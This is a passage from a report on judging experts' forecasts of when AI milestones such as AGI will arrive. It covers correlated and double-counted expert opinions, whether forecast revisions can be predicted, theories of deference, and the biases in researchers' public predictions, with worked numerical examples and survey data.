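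The ratio also depends on when the reader thinks the milestone would arrive if it doesn't arrive by 2030. An expert who expects it in 2032 will sound much like one who expects it in 2030. If most of the reader's remaining probability lies in the early 2030s, an optimistic remark is almost as likely in either case, and the ratio should be close to 1. If most of it lies after 2060, the same remark is much stronger evidence for arrival by 2030.

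### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios from several experts is correct only if, once we know whether the milestone is near, hearing one expert's opinion doesn't help us predict what the others will say. Experts who read the same papers and talk to each other don't meet that condition. If a reader multiplied their ratios anyway, ten experts with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and take a 20% estimate to above 99.99%.

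Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much the dependence costs. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a quantity, such as the year of a milestone. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two experts' errors have the same correlation, *r*. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts of the same quality would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. If we set the two equal, the equivalent number of independent experts is

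*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten experts with a correlation of 0.8, this is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2.

| Error correlation | Ten experts are worth | Any number of experts are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A group of experts is worth at most 1 ÷ *r* independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is 0.2, the 1,714 researchers who answered AI Impacts' HLMI question in 2023 are worth about five independent ones. A larger sample gives a more precise measure of what researchers think, but does little to remove the errors they share.

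Suppose the ten experts, each with a ratio of 3, all give the same estimate and their errors correlate at 0.8. Their combined ratio is then 3 to the power of 1.2, or 3.8, which moves the reader from 20% to 49%. One expert alone would have moved the reader to 43%.

The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that no expert has a bias the reader could correct. It also assumes that their errors follow a joint normal distribution, which Clemen and Winkler consider a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. This assumption fits AGI dates less well, since many forecasters assign some probability to "never".

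Choosing *r* is harder. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts from earlier studies: 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The average was 0.60 among 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. These figures suggest that 0.8 is not unusual, but they may overstate *r*, which is the correlation between the experts' errors. Two good forecasters will give similar answers partly because both are close to the truth.

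Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, gives a reason to expect lower values of *r*. He used panels whose answers could later be compared with the true values, and found only modest dependence between experts in how close their median forecasts came to the truth. Agreement within a panel also did not predict how well it performed. So unanimity among AI experts is not by itself a sign that they are right, and it doesn't prove that they share a mistake either. Nobody can calculate *r* for AGI dates until there are outcomes to compare them with, so it is sensible to try several values. Even a modest *r* of 0.2 makes ten experts count as fewer than four independent ones.

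Broomell and Budescu also model why experts' opinions are correlated. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available clues, with some random error. Experts agree more when the clues point the same way, when there are more clues, and when the experts weight them similarly. They agree less when their random errors are larger, so a panel can look independent because its members are unreliable. Earlier work by Hogarth, which they discuss, found that adding an expert who differs from the group can be better than adding the most accurate candidate. A labour economist may therefore contribute more to a group of ten machine-learning researchers than an eleventh would, even if the economist is slightly less accurate.

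Double counting is easiest to see with a benchmark. Suppose a new model gets a surprisingly high score, and a reader decides that this is twice as likely if the milestone is near as if it is not. That likelihood ratio of 2 raises the reader's estimate that the milestone is near from 20% to 33%. Over the next few days, ten experts say that the score has shortened their timelines. If the reader applies a ratio of 2 for each of them as well, the reader counts the same score 11 times, the combined ratio is 2,048, and the estimate reaches 99.8%.

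To avoid this, the reader should ask how likely the experts' reactions were, given the score. The reactions add nothing if these ten experts would have reacted the same way to any high score, but they do add evidence if the experts know things about the score that the reader doesn't, such as whether the questions had leaked into the training data. Perhaps all ten reactions together justify a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would move the reader from 33% to 37.5%.

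Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in response to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Someone who has already updated on the report shouldn't treat their revision as a separate discovery. The revision is evidence about how specialists interpret the report, and its likelihood ratio should reflect only that.

A reader's starting estimate can already include the expert's opinion. For example, the LEAP panel's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. If a reader uses that 20% as a prior and then updates it with a likelihood ratio for a remark by one of the panelists, the reader counts that panelist's opinion twice.

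When experts share some evidence, a reader has to combine their estimates without counting that evidence twice. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies this problem in general. In a simple case, two experts and a reader all start at 20%. Both experts see the same benchmark result, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and each also sees a separate private result with a ratio of 1.5. Each expert's total ratio is 3, so both report 43%. Multiplying the two totals counts the benchmark twice and gives 69%. Counting it once gives the correct ratio of 4.5 (2 × 1.5 × 1.5) and a probability of 53%, which is higher than either expert's estimate because each has evidence the other lacks. The reader needs to know which evidence the experts share to work this out, so an expert who explains their reasons is more useful than one who gives only a number.

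### Why revisions should not be predictable

A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year should be more confident now, because she already believes the evidence will support greater confidence. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* gives a general version of this rule for any better-informed expert, including one's rational future self. The rule assumes that the future self keeps all of today's evidence and is certain of her own probabilities.

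The company head from earlier illustrates the rule. His usual optimistic remark raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 22%, and his rare pessimistic one lowers it to 11%. The reader expects the optimistic remark 82% of the time and the pessimistic one 18%, so the weighted average of the two resulting estimates is still 20%. The reader can be fairly sure that the next interview will raise their estimate slightly, but the small likely rise and the large unlikely fall cancel out on average.

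This matters when tracking forecasts over time, because median dates drift later even when the only news is that the milestone hasn't arrived. Take the invented forecaster from the start of this report, who gave a 10% chance to 2027 and had a median at the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without the milestone, she removes that 10%, her median moves to about October 2033, and her chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 44%. She could have foreseen that both changes were likely. They don't break the rule, because she also saw a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive in 2027, which would have raised the 50% to 100%. The best way to test whether revisions are predictable is therefore to track the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but most published series give only medians.

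#### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has asked published researchers almost the same HLMI question since 2016. The first two medians below are from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the third is from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last is the one Portfolio reported.

| Survey | Median for HLMI | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
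| 2016 | 2061 | 352 authors from two conferences |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 738 authors from the same two conferences |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2,778 authors from six venues |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 1,580 authors after screening |

All three changes moved the date earlier. (The 2023 page gives the 2022 median as 2060, but this doesn't affect the point.) The median for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. This looks like a failure to anticipate progress, since uneventful years should have pushed the dates later. But three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is an obvious cause of the largest change. A rational forecaster should make a large revision after large news, unless the news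 was foreseeable.

There is a hint that some of the later shift in forecasts for human-level AI was predictable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers and compares the answers with those from 2016. The median date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034, while the median for human-level AI had barely changed. Researchers who kept finding that particular tasks were closer than they had thought might have expected their broader forecasts to move earlier too, though this is easier to say after 2023 than it was before.

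In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2060 from a new sample, close to the 2058 they got by reanalysing the 2016 answers with the same method. But they gave the new sample an easier milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the similar medians could hide a move towards later dates. For this reason, AI Impacts regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own.

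Zhang and colleagues also sent the original question again to all 352 of the 2016 respondents, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The median for this group moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. This is the only comparison here where the same people answered the same question twice, and the change is in the opposite direction to the main series.

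#### Different people or different views

A survey's median can move without anyone changing their mind, because the mix of respondents can change. AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves. Suppose one group of researchers gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2047 and another gives it 60%. If a third of the respondents come from the second group, the average chance by 2047 is 40%. If two thirds do, it is 50%, and 2047 becomes the survey's median.

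Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia predicted timelines 49% shorter than those who had taken it in North America. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, which could have changed the mix of countries and specialities. It also began paying participants. Nobody has shown that these changes to the survey account for much of the 12-year change in the estimate. Forecasts for most of the 32 tasks in both surveys also moved earlier, which could reflect either a real change of view or a more optimistic sample. Comparing only authors from the original two conferences would help, and surveying the same people again would be better still. AI Impacts tried this in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey.

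#### Forecasts that moved later

The Metaculus median for AGI moved later over 2025 and into 2026, reaching 2033 by February 2026. Some of that shift comes from time passing without AGI arriving. Some could come from a change in who was forecasting, since anyone can join or leave the site. The rest may be a response to progress that seemed slower than people had expected, which is the reason Kokotajlo gave in November 2025 for moving his own dates later.

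His record shows the risk of extrapolating from a run of revisions. By January 2026 he had moved his AGI median later three times in a row, but his next two revisions both moved his median for the automated coder earlier.

A reader who is confident that a group will keep revising its estimate in one direction should make the expected revision now. For example, someone who expects the next AI Impacts median to be 2037 has little reason to treat 2042 as the group's best estimate. But the surveys' estimates moved earlier while those from Metaculus and the 49 re-surveyed researchers moved later, so the record gives little support for that confidence.

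### What it means to treat someone as an expert

Deferring to an expert is simpler than working out likelihood ratios. Under a definition that goes back to the philosopher Haim Gaifman's 1988 work, you treat someone as an expert on a question if, on learning that her probability is *x*, you make yours *x* too. *Reflection and Disagreement* uses the example of a local weather forecaster. If she gives rain a 60% chance, you do too.

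Copying an expert's probability works badly if the reader knows something that the expert doesn't. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes a second kind of deference, to a "guru". The reader adopts the probability that the guru would have if she also had the reader's extra evidence. LEAP's experts, for instance, gave their AGI forecasts before the METR report, so a reader who treats them as gurus should use the forecasts they would give after reading it. This requires the reader to judge how they would respond to the report.

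An expert may also doubt her own judgement. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest in *Deference Done Better* and show that the copying rule fails for them. If you learn exactly what the best-informed person believes, you are certain that those opinions are the best-informed ones, but she may not be. You then can't copy all her opinions, because you don't share her doubt.

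Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to let her make any decision for you, using her probabilities instead of yours. They prove that you defer in this sense exactly when learning that her estimate of something is at least a given value would make yours at least that value too, and likewise for "at most". You may end up more confident than she is. If a forecaster only ever says 20% or 80%, and the side she favours turns out right 95% of the time, you should go to 95% when she says 80%. You would still rather rely on her than on your own guess. The definition also extends to deferring on only some questions, so you can trust an engineer about what a model can do but not about how quickly hospitals will buy it.

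Elga says that a reader who regards someone as an epistemic peer, roughly an equal in judgement, should give that person's conclusions the same weight as their own. The natural way to do this is to average the two estimates. Gallow proved that averaging two experts' estimates conflicts with deferring to each expert separately, unless the reader is certain that the experts will agree.

His example has two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, who have each given rain a chance of either one third or two thirds. You plan to adopt either forecast if you hear it alone, and to take the average if you hear both. You learn that Al said one third. When you hear Bert's forecast too, you will stay at one third if he agreed with Al and move to a half if he said two thirds. Unless you are sure that Bert agreed, your probability should already be above one third, so you can't adopt Al's forecast as planned.

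The weaker condition from Dorst and colleagues doesn't help in this example, because it still requires your estimate to be one third or below after hearing Al. Gallow suggests two solutions. One is to rank the experts and always defer to the higher-ranked one, using the other's opinion only as evidence of what the first thinks. That is hard to defend for AGI, where no forecaster has a record that would justify it. The other is to accept that you may defer to neither expert alone. In the probabilities he uses to illustrate this, hearing one third from Al should move your estimate to 42%. So anyone who intends to average several opinions should move only part of the way to the first one they hear.

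*How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (Wroński and Gyenis, 2024) extends the proof to more ways of combining forecasts. It also examines several ways around the proof, including methods whose result can lie outside the range of the experts' numbers. Gallow finds it implausible that your estimate could be anything other than *x* after two experts both say *x*. That seems reasonable for his forecasters, who compare notes before they publish. But the two experts with overlapping evidence both said 43%, and the correct answer was 53%. A reader can defer to either of those experts alone without contradiction, as long as they combine the evidence instead of averaging the numbers when they hear both.

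## Biases in the public remarks of prominent researchers

A remark from a prominent AI researcher can mislead in two ways. The speaker may predict a milestone too early or too late, for example because of money or pride in a method. Or the view may be sound but untypical, and get more attention because people who hold it speak up more often and reporters prefer to quote them. A reader who knows the usual direction of these biases can allow for them when choosing a likelihood ratio. Much of the evidence about these biases comes from one collection of old predictions, and its best-known result was wrong for years.

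### The dataset of public predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) turned each of the 95 into a single year. If someone gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. If someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He conceded in *AI timeline predictions* that this process had certainly introduced some biases.

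The paper's best-known claim was that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. In both groups, more than a third put AI 16 to 25 years away (21 and 13 predictions, respectively). The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of this kind, which would leave little reason to prefer AI researchers' guesses to journalists'.

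Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it had eight columns for how the person had reached the prediction. One of these, "expert authority", had exactly 62 entries. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed there had been an error, and Sotala suggested that they had misread this column.

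"Expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument was therefore counted with the non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, counted as a non-expert, while the magazine writer Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

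Grace published a new breakdown by occupation, for which Armstrong supplied the figures:

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose the 10–25 year range twice as often as other AI researchers, but the groups are tiny. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers and 6 of 22 by other AI researchers, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it doesn't show that experts predict better.

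The original claim still circulates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warned that the finding was in doubt, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the word "indistinguishable" in 2026 without mentioning the correction Grace had published ten years earlier.

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how AI Impacts has since cleaned the data. The group removed duplicates, survey results listed as one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, which left 65. In place of Armstrong's single year, it recorded the latest year by which a speaker implied that AI was still improbable and the earliest by which they implied it was probable. Someone who says only "not by 2080" supplies only the first year. The medians were 2033 and 2037. The cleaned dataset is still a small sample, since AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public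 predictions by 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Who enters the field and who becomes famous

People who think AGI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it. Suppose 30% of computer science students expect AGI within 30 years, and these students are three times as likely as the rest to specialise in it. Then 56% of the specialists will hold that view (0.3 × 3 ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7)) before they have learned anything that supports it.

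AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection bias makes experts' dates too early, possibly by decades. Among predictions in the dataset made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for the six people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts thinks most of the bias is among the AGI researchers, because they are a small, self-selected group whose predictions differ from those of a much larger group.

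AGI researchers may expect AI sooner than other AI researchers do because they know more about the subject. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* gives this as one possible explanation, alongside selection and over-optimism about one's own project, and the dataset can't separate them. The gap between the two groups is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the selection bias. Selection may also have weakened, since a career in AGI was eccentric twenty years ago but many people now join the field because it pays well.

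The media's choice of whom to quote is another source of bias. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that people who see the world through one big idea forecast badly but tell clear, confident stories, which suit journalists. This selection pushes quoted remarks about AI milestones towards certainty, whether the predicted date is early or late.

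The experts in Tetlock's forecasting study were mostly commentators on world affairs, and nobody has repeated the study with AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton became famous for successful research on neural networks, which won him a Nobel Prize, so his fame is better evidence of his knowledge than of his forecasting skill. Readers should probably take a famous researcher's reasons seriously but widen the range around any date they give.

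### Financial and institutional interest

A company that needs billions of dollars for computing benefits if investors believe AGI is close. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes several company heads who gave early dates, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term. Interests can also encourage skepticism. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells business software, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". A firm that fears regulation also has a reason to play down what its systems will soon do.

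The heads of AI companies give earlier dates for AGI than most outside experts, which could reflect their financial interest or a sincere belief. Some people without that interest agree with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares to remain free to criticise the company, has given dates about as early as its leaders'. A financial interest is a good reason to treat an early date as weak evidence, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far off.

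Institutional ties can also affect the evidence that outside experts respond to. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. People who commented on the score that day may not have known that OpenAI had funded the test.

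### Attachment to a research programme

Researchers tend to think well of the approach they have spent years on. This bias makes their predicted dates earlier when that approach leads the field and later when a rival approach does. Yann LeCun, who argues that language models lack the understanding of the world that general intelligence needs, has proposed an alternative design. His public remarks would sound the same whether attachment to this design made him sceptical of language models or he developed the design because he had seen real limits in them.

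Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". People can often estimate how long known work will take, at least when they aren't doing it themselves, but nobody is good at predicting when someone will have a new idea. A researcher who is confident in an approach will see the remaining work on AGI as grind, while a critic will say that it still needs an insight. A date from either is only as good as that judgement, so the reader should ask what supports it. Remarks that go against a speaker's own programme carry more weight, for the same reason that a sceptic's optimism does.

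### The pull of striking claims

People rarely announce what they think everyone already believes, and a book about AI has to give people a reason to read it. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts expects this to make both very early and very late predictions more likely to be published. Other effects favour only early predictions. For example, someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to worry about it, and so to write about it, than someone who expects it in a hundred.

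Even a neutral topic can produce a biased record of predictions. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median of the published predictions falls in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

People who collect predictions add their own bias when they record "AI by this date" as a prediction but ignore "no AI by this date". Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the original dataset listed only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. It also included several predictions of exactly 70 years from a group whose members apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the first answer went into the dataset, so whoever chose the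 number 70 largely determined the recorded predictions.

### Misquotation

Press reports can make a forecast seem earlier or later than it is. The headline that put Kokotajlo's AGI forecast at 2034 made him look more sceptical than he was, but when a report drops a hedge, the speaker usually sounds more certain of an early date. Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026. Three months later, according to Gizmodo, he said in Davos that "we will have" systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He may have become more confident, spoken more loosely than he writes, or hedged in a sentence that the article omits. An analyst would need the full recording to tell.

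Gizmodo also reports that experts gave the industry's timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The 23% is the LEAP panel's forecast of its own vote, so the article repeats the original misreading.

Sometimes the speaker and the questioner mean different things. The writer Alexander Kruel interviewed AI researchers about when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as people. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. AI Impacts noticed the mismatch only because both men could explain their answers in the interviews. It would not have been visible in a short survey or a news quotation.

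### No penalty for error

Experts forecast best when they quickly find out whether they were right, but people who predict AGI wait decades to learn this. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a theory that this leads them to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years, which is near enough to make their work sound important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. The experts' predictions do cluster at 16 to 25 years, but this supports the theory only weakly, since about two thirds fell outside that range. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, as if the date kept moving back. However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other, so some similarity is expected.

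A few researchers accept a public penalty for being wrong. Rodney Brooks explains in *predictions scorecard* that he published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, in forms such as "no earlier than" a given year, and that he marks them in public. But self-marking has limits. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil graded 108 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 89 "entirely correct" and one "just wrong". The magazine calls scoring them "a difficult and contentious exercise", since vague wording leaves room for a generous marker. The penalty for error is also growing, because company heads now make six-month predictions that anyone can check.

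### The claim that people predict AI within their own lifetimes

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, each person's date fell close to the year they would turn 70. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalised this in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which also credits the journalist Joel Garreau, into a law that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. The supposed motive is a wish to escape death.

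Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly collected his own and found that half of the predictors expected superhuman AI before they died, assuming they lived to 100. That assumption is generous, and half isn't a striking share.

The AI dataset allows two better tests of whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives. Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancy for 55 predictors and found that only 12 of them (22%) had put AI within five years of their expected death. Predictions spread evenly over 45 years would give the same share. A 70-year-old with this bias would also expect AI much sooner than a 30-year-old would, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted waiting time.

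So the claim probably fails for human-level AI, which is also evidence against wishful thinking strongly influencing these dates. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the claim could still hold for mind uploading, which might save the predictor's life in a way that human-level AI would not.

### Remarks that affect what they predict

A forecast can affect when the event it predicts happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry based its plans on it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

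A forecast of early AGI could help fulfil itself by attracting money and talent, or it could frighten governments into slowing development. Nobody has measured either effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because we can't observe the same decade without the forecast. A self-fulfilling forecast is still accurate, so it isn't an error for someone who only wants to know the date. But a speaker who knows that forecasts can have these effects may choose a date to produce one, and the remark is then better evidence of what the speaker wants than of what the speaker believes.

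### Public statements compared with surveys

Some of these biases should be weaker in surveys. Respondents don't need a striking view to take part, their answers are usually anonymous, and most decide whether to participate before they see the questions. AI Impacts therefore compared the medians of several surveys with those of public statements by similar people:

| Survey | Respondents | Median of similar public statements | Survey median |
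|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 |
| Kruel interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 |

About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest were roughly in line with them. AI Impacts concludes that public statements run early by less than a decade, though this is a very rough estimate. The largest gap, in the last row, depends on using 2062 for people outside AI and futurism. AI Impacts' own median for that group since 2000 is 2101, which would make the survey earlier than the statements. The Kruel interviews also count as both surveys and statements. On the other hand, a speaker who says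 "AI by 2060" may think AI is likely much sooner, so the true gap could be larger than the table suggests.

All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. The bias probably still runs in the same direction, since the reasons for it still apply, but subtracting a decade from the dates speakers give today would make no sense when some are only two years away.

Surveys can also be biased, if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Suppose they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the other 85% would have said 40%. The average for everyone contacted would be 41.5%, and it would not reach 50% until after 2047.

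Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey leans towards alarm. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for work on AI risk. To limit response bias, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the content in the invitation. They also checked for this bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so the sample wasn't full of enthusiasts. Respondents from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample, so the venues added in 2023 explain little of the move to earlier dates between the two surveys.

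These checks are reassuring but indirect, since nobody knows what the non-respondents think. The survey's respondents still represent the field much better than the researchers who appear in the news.

### Remarks that proved too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they were nowhere near that capable. Simon was forecasting capability, though people often quote the line as a forecast of mass unemployment. He argued in the same book that people would keep their jobs wherever they had a comparative advantage over machines.

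The most famous example may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later insisted that he had been misquoted. The 2012 comparison counted the reporter, Brad Darrach, as an expert. Darrach also wrote that other researchers found Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and that many of them suggested 15 years. If he reported their views accurately, the article is fair evidence of optimism in the field, but the three-to-eight-year figure shouldn't be treated as Minsky's prediction.

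Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hinton knew much more about neural networks than about hospitals, and the growth in jobs shows that his advice about training was bad. It doesn't by itself refute his claim about reading scans, because radiologists do much else.

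In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, which many reports left out. He didn't say whose code he meant. For the whole industry, the forecast was far too early. Google, a heavy user of AI, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of its code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. In October Amodei said that 90% was already true within Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Different ways of counting could explain the mismatch. If he meant only Anthropic's code, he was roughly right about the direction and probably some months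 early.

### Remarks that proved too late

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI wasn't yet good enough for that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. He suggested easier contests with numerical answers instead of written proofs. In July, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Tao's judgement fitted the models he could use. When the MathArena project tested public models on the same problems, the best scored about 31%. The laboratories had better systems they hadn't released, so his error came more from missing information than from any dislike of AI. Experts surveyed in 2022 had also underestimated progress, expecting the gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo.

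When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, it published comments from leading mathematicians. Timothy Gowers said that getting even one question right was well beyond existing AI, and Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for several years at least. The following month, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, although Epoch measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI later released. The comments concerned some of the hardest problems, and o3 solved mostly easier ones, but the comments still soon looked too cautious. Epoch later added an even harder tier and declared it saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Gowers had described existing systems and given no date, so only Tao's comment was a forecast. Saturation came less than two years after his comment, sooner than he expected.

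A dispute over mathematics in April 2025 is harder to judge. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year. The same month Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis published an essay on that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, where leading models had scored below 5% on written proofs. The results were real, but readers who took them as a sign of slow progress were proved wrong within four months, when AI models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

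That doesn't make Schmidt right. He never said how to compare an AI with a graduate student, who spends years on one problem, so his supporters and critics can each choose a test that suits them. OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can't show whether he was right either, because it came after his deadline and remains unverified. In the same speech, he also predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which didn't happen.

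### Why picked examples cannot measure a bias

Schmidt's speech could appear in a list of forecasts that were too early or in one that was broadly right, depending on which sentence the compiler chose. Longer lists have the same problem. Suppose the 1,300 public predictions that AI Impacts knew of were unbiased, with half turning out too early and half too late. A sceptic could still collect 650 that were too early, and an enthusiast could collect 650 that were too late. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show whether researchers tend to expect AI too soon or too late.

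Until a milestone arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong, which makes the selection worse. A forecast of AGI by 1985 had failed by 1986, but nobody can show that a forecast of AGI in 2150 is too late until AGI arrives. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's dataset were therefore too early, and they would have been even if researchers as a whole had been too pessimistic. Once a milestone arrives, everyone who predicted a later date turns out to have been too cautious. This is why the well-known failed forecasts about general intelligence are mostly optimistic, while the recent ones about mathematics are mostly pessimistic.

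Single cases help explain how forecasts go wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known examples and found general overconfidence. But people remember predictions that were bold, wrong or both, so we can't use five famous ones to estimate how often researchers are overconfident or by how much. Measuring that requires fixing the list of forecasts before the outcomes are known, including the people who said "not by then", and scoring every forecast by the same rule.

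## Choosing experts who have no scored record

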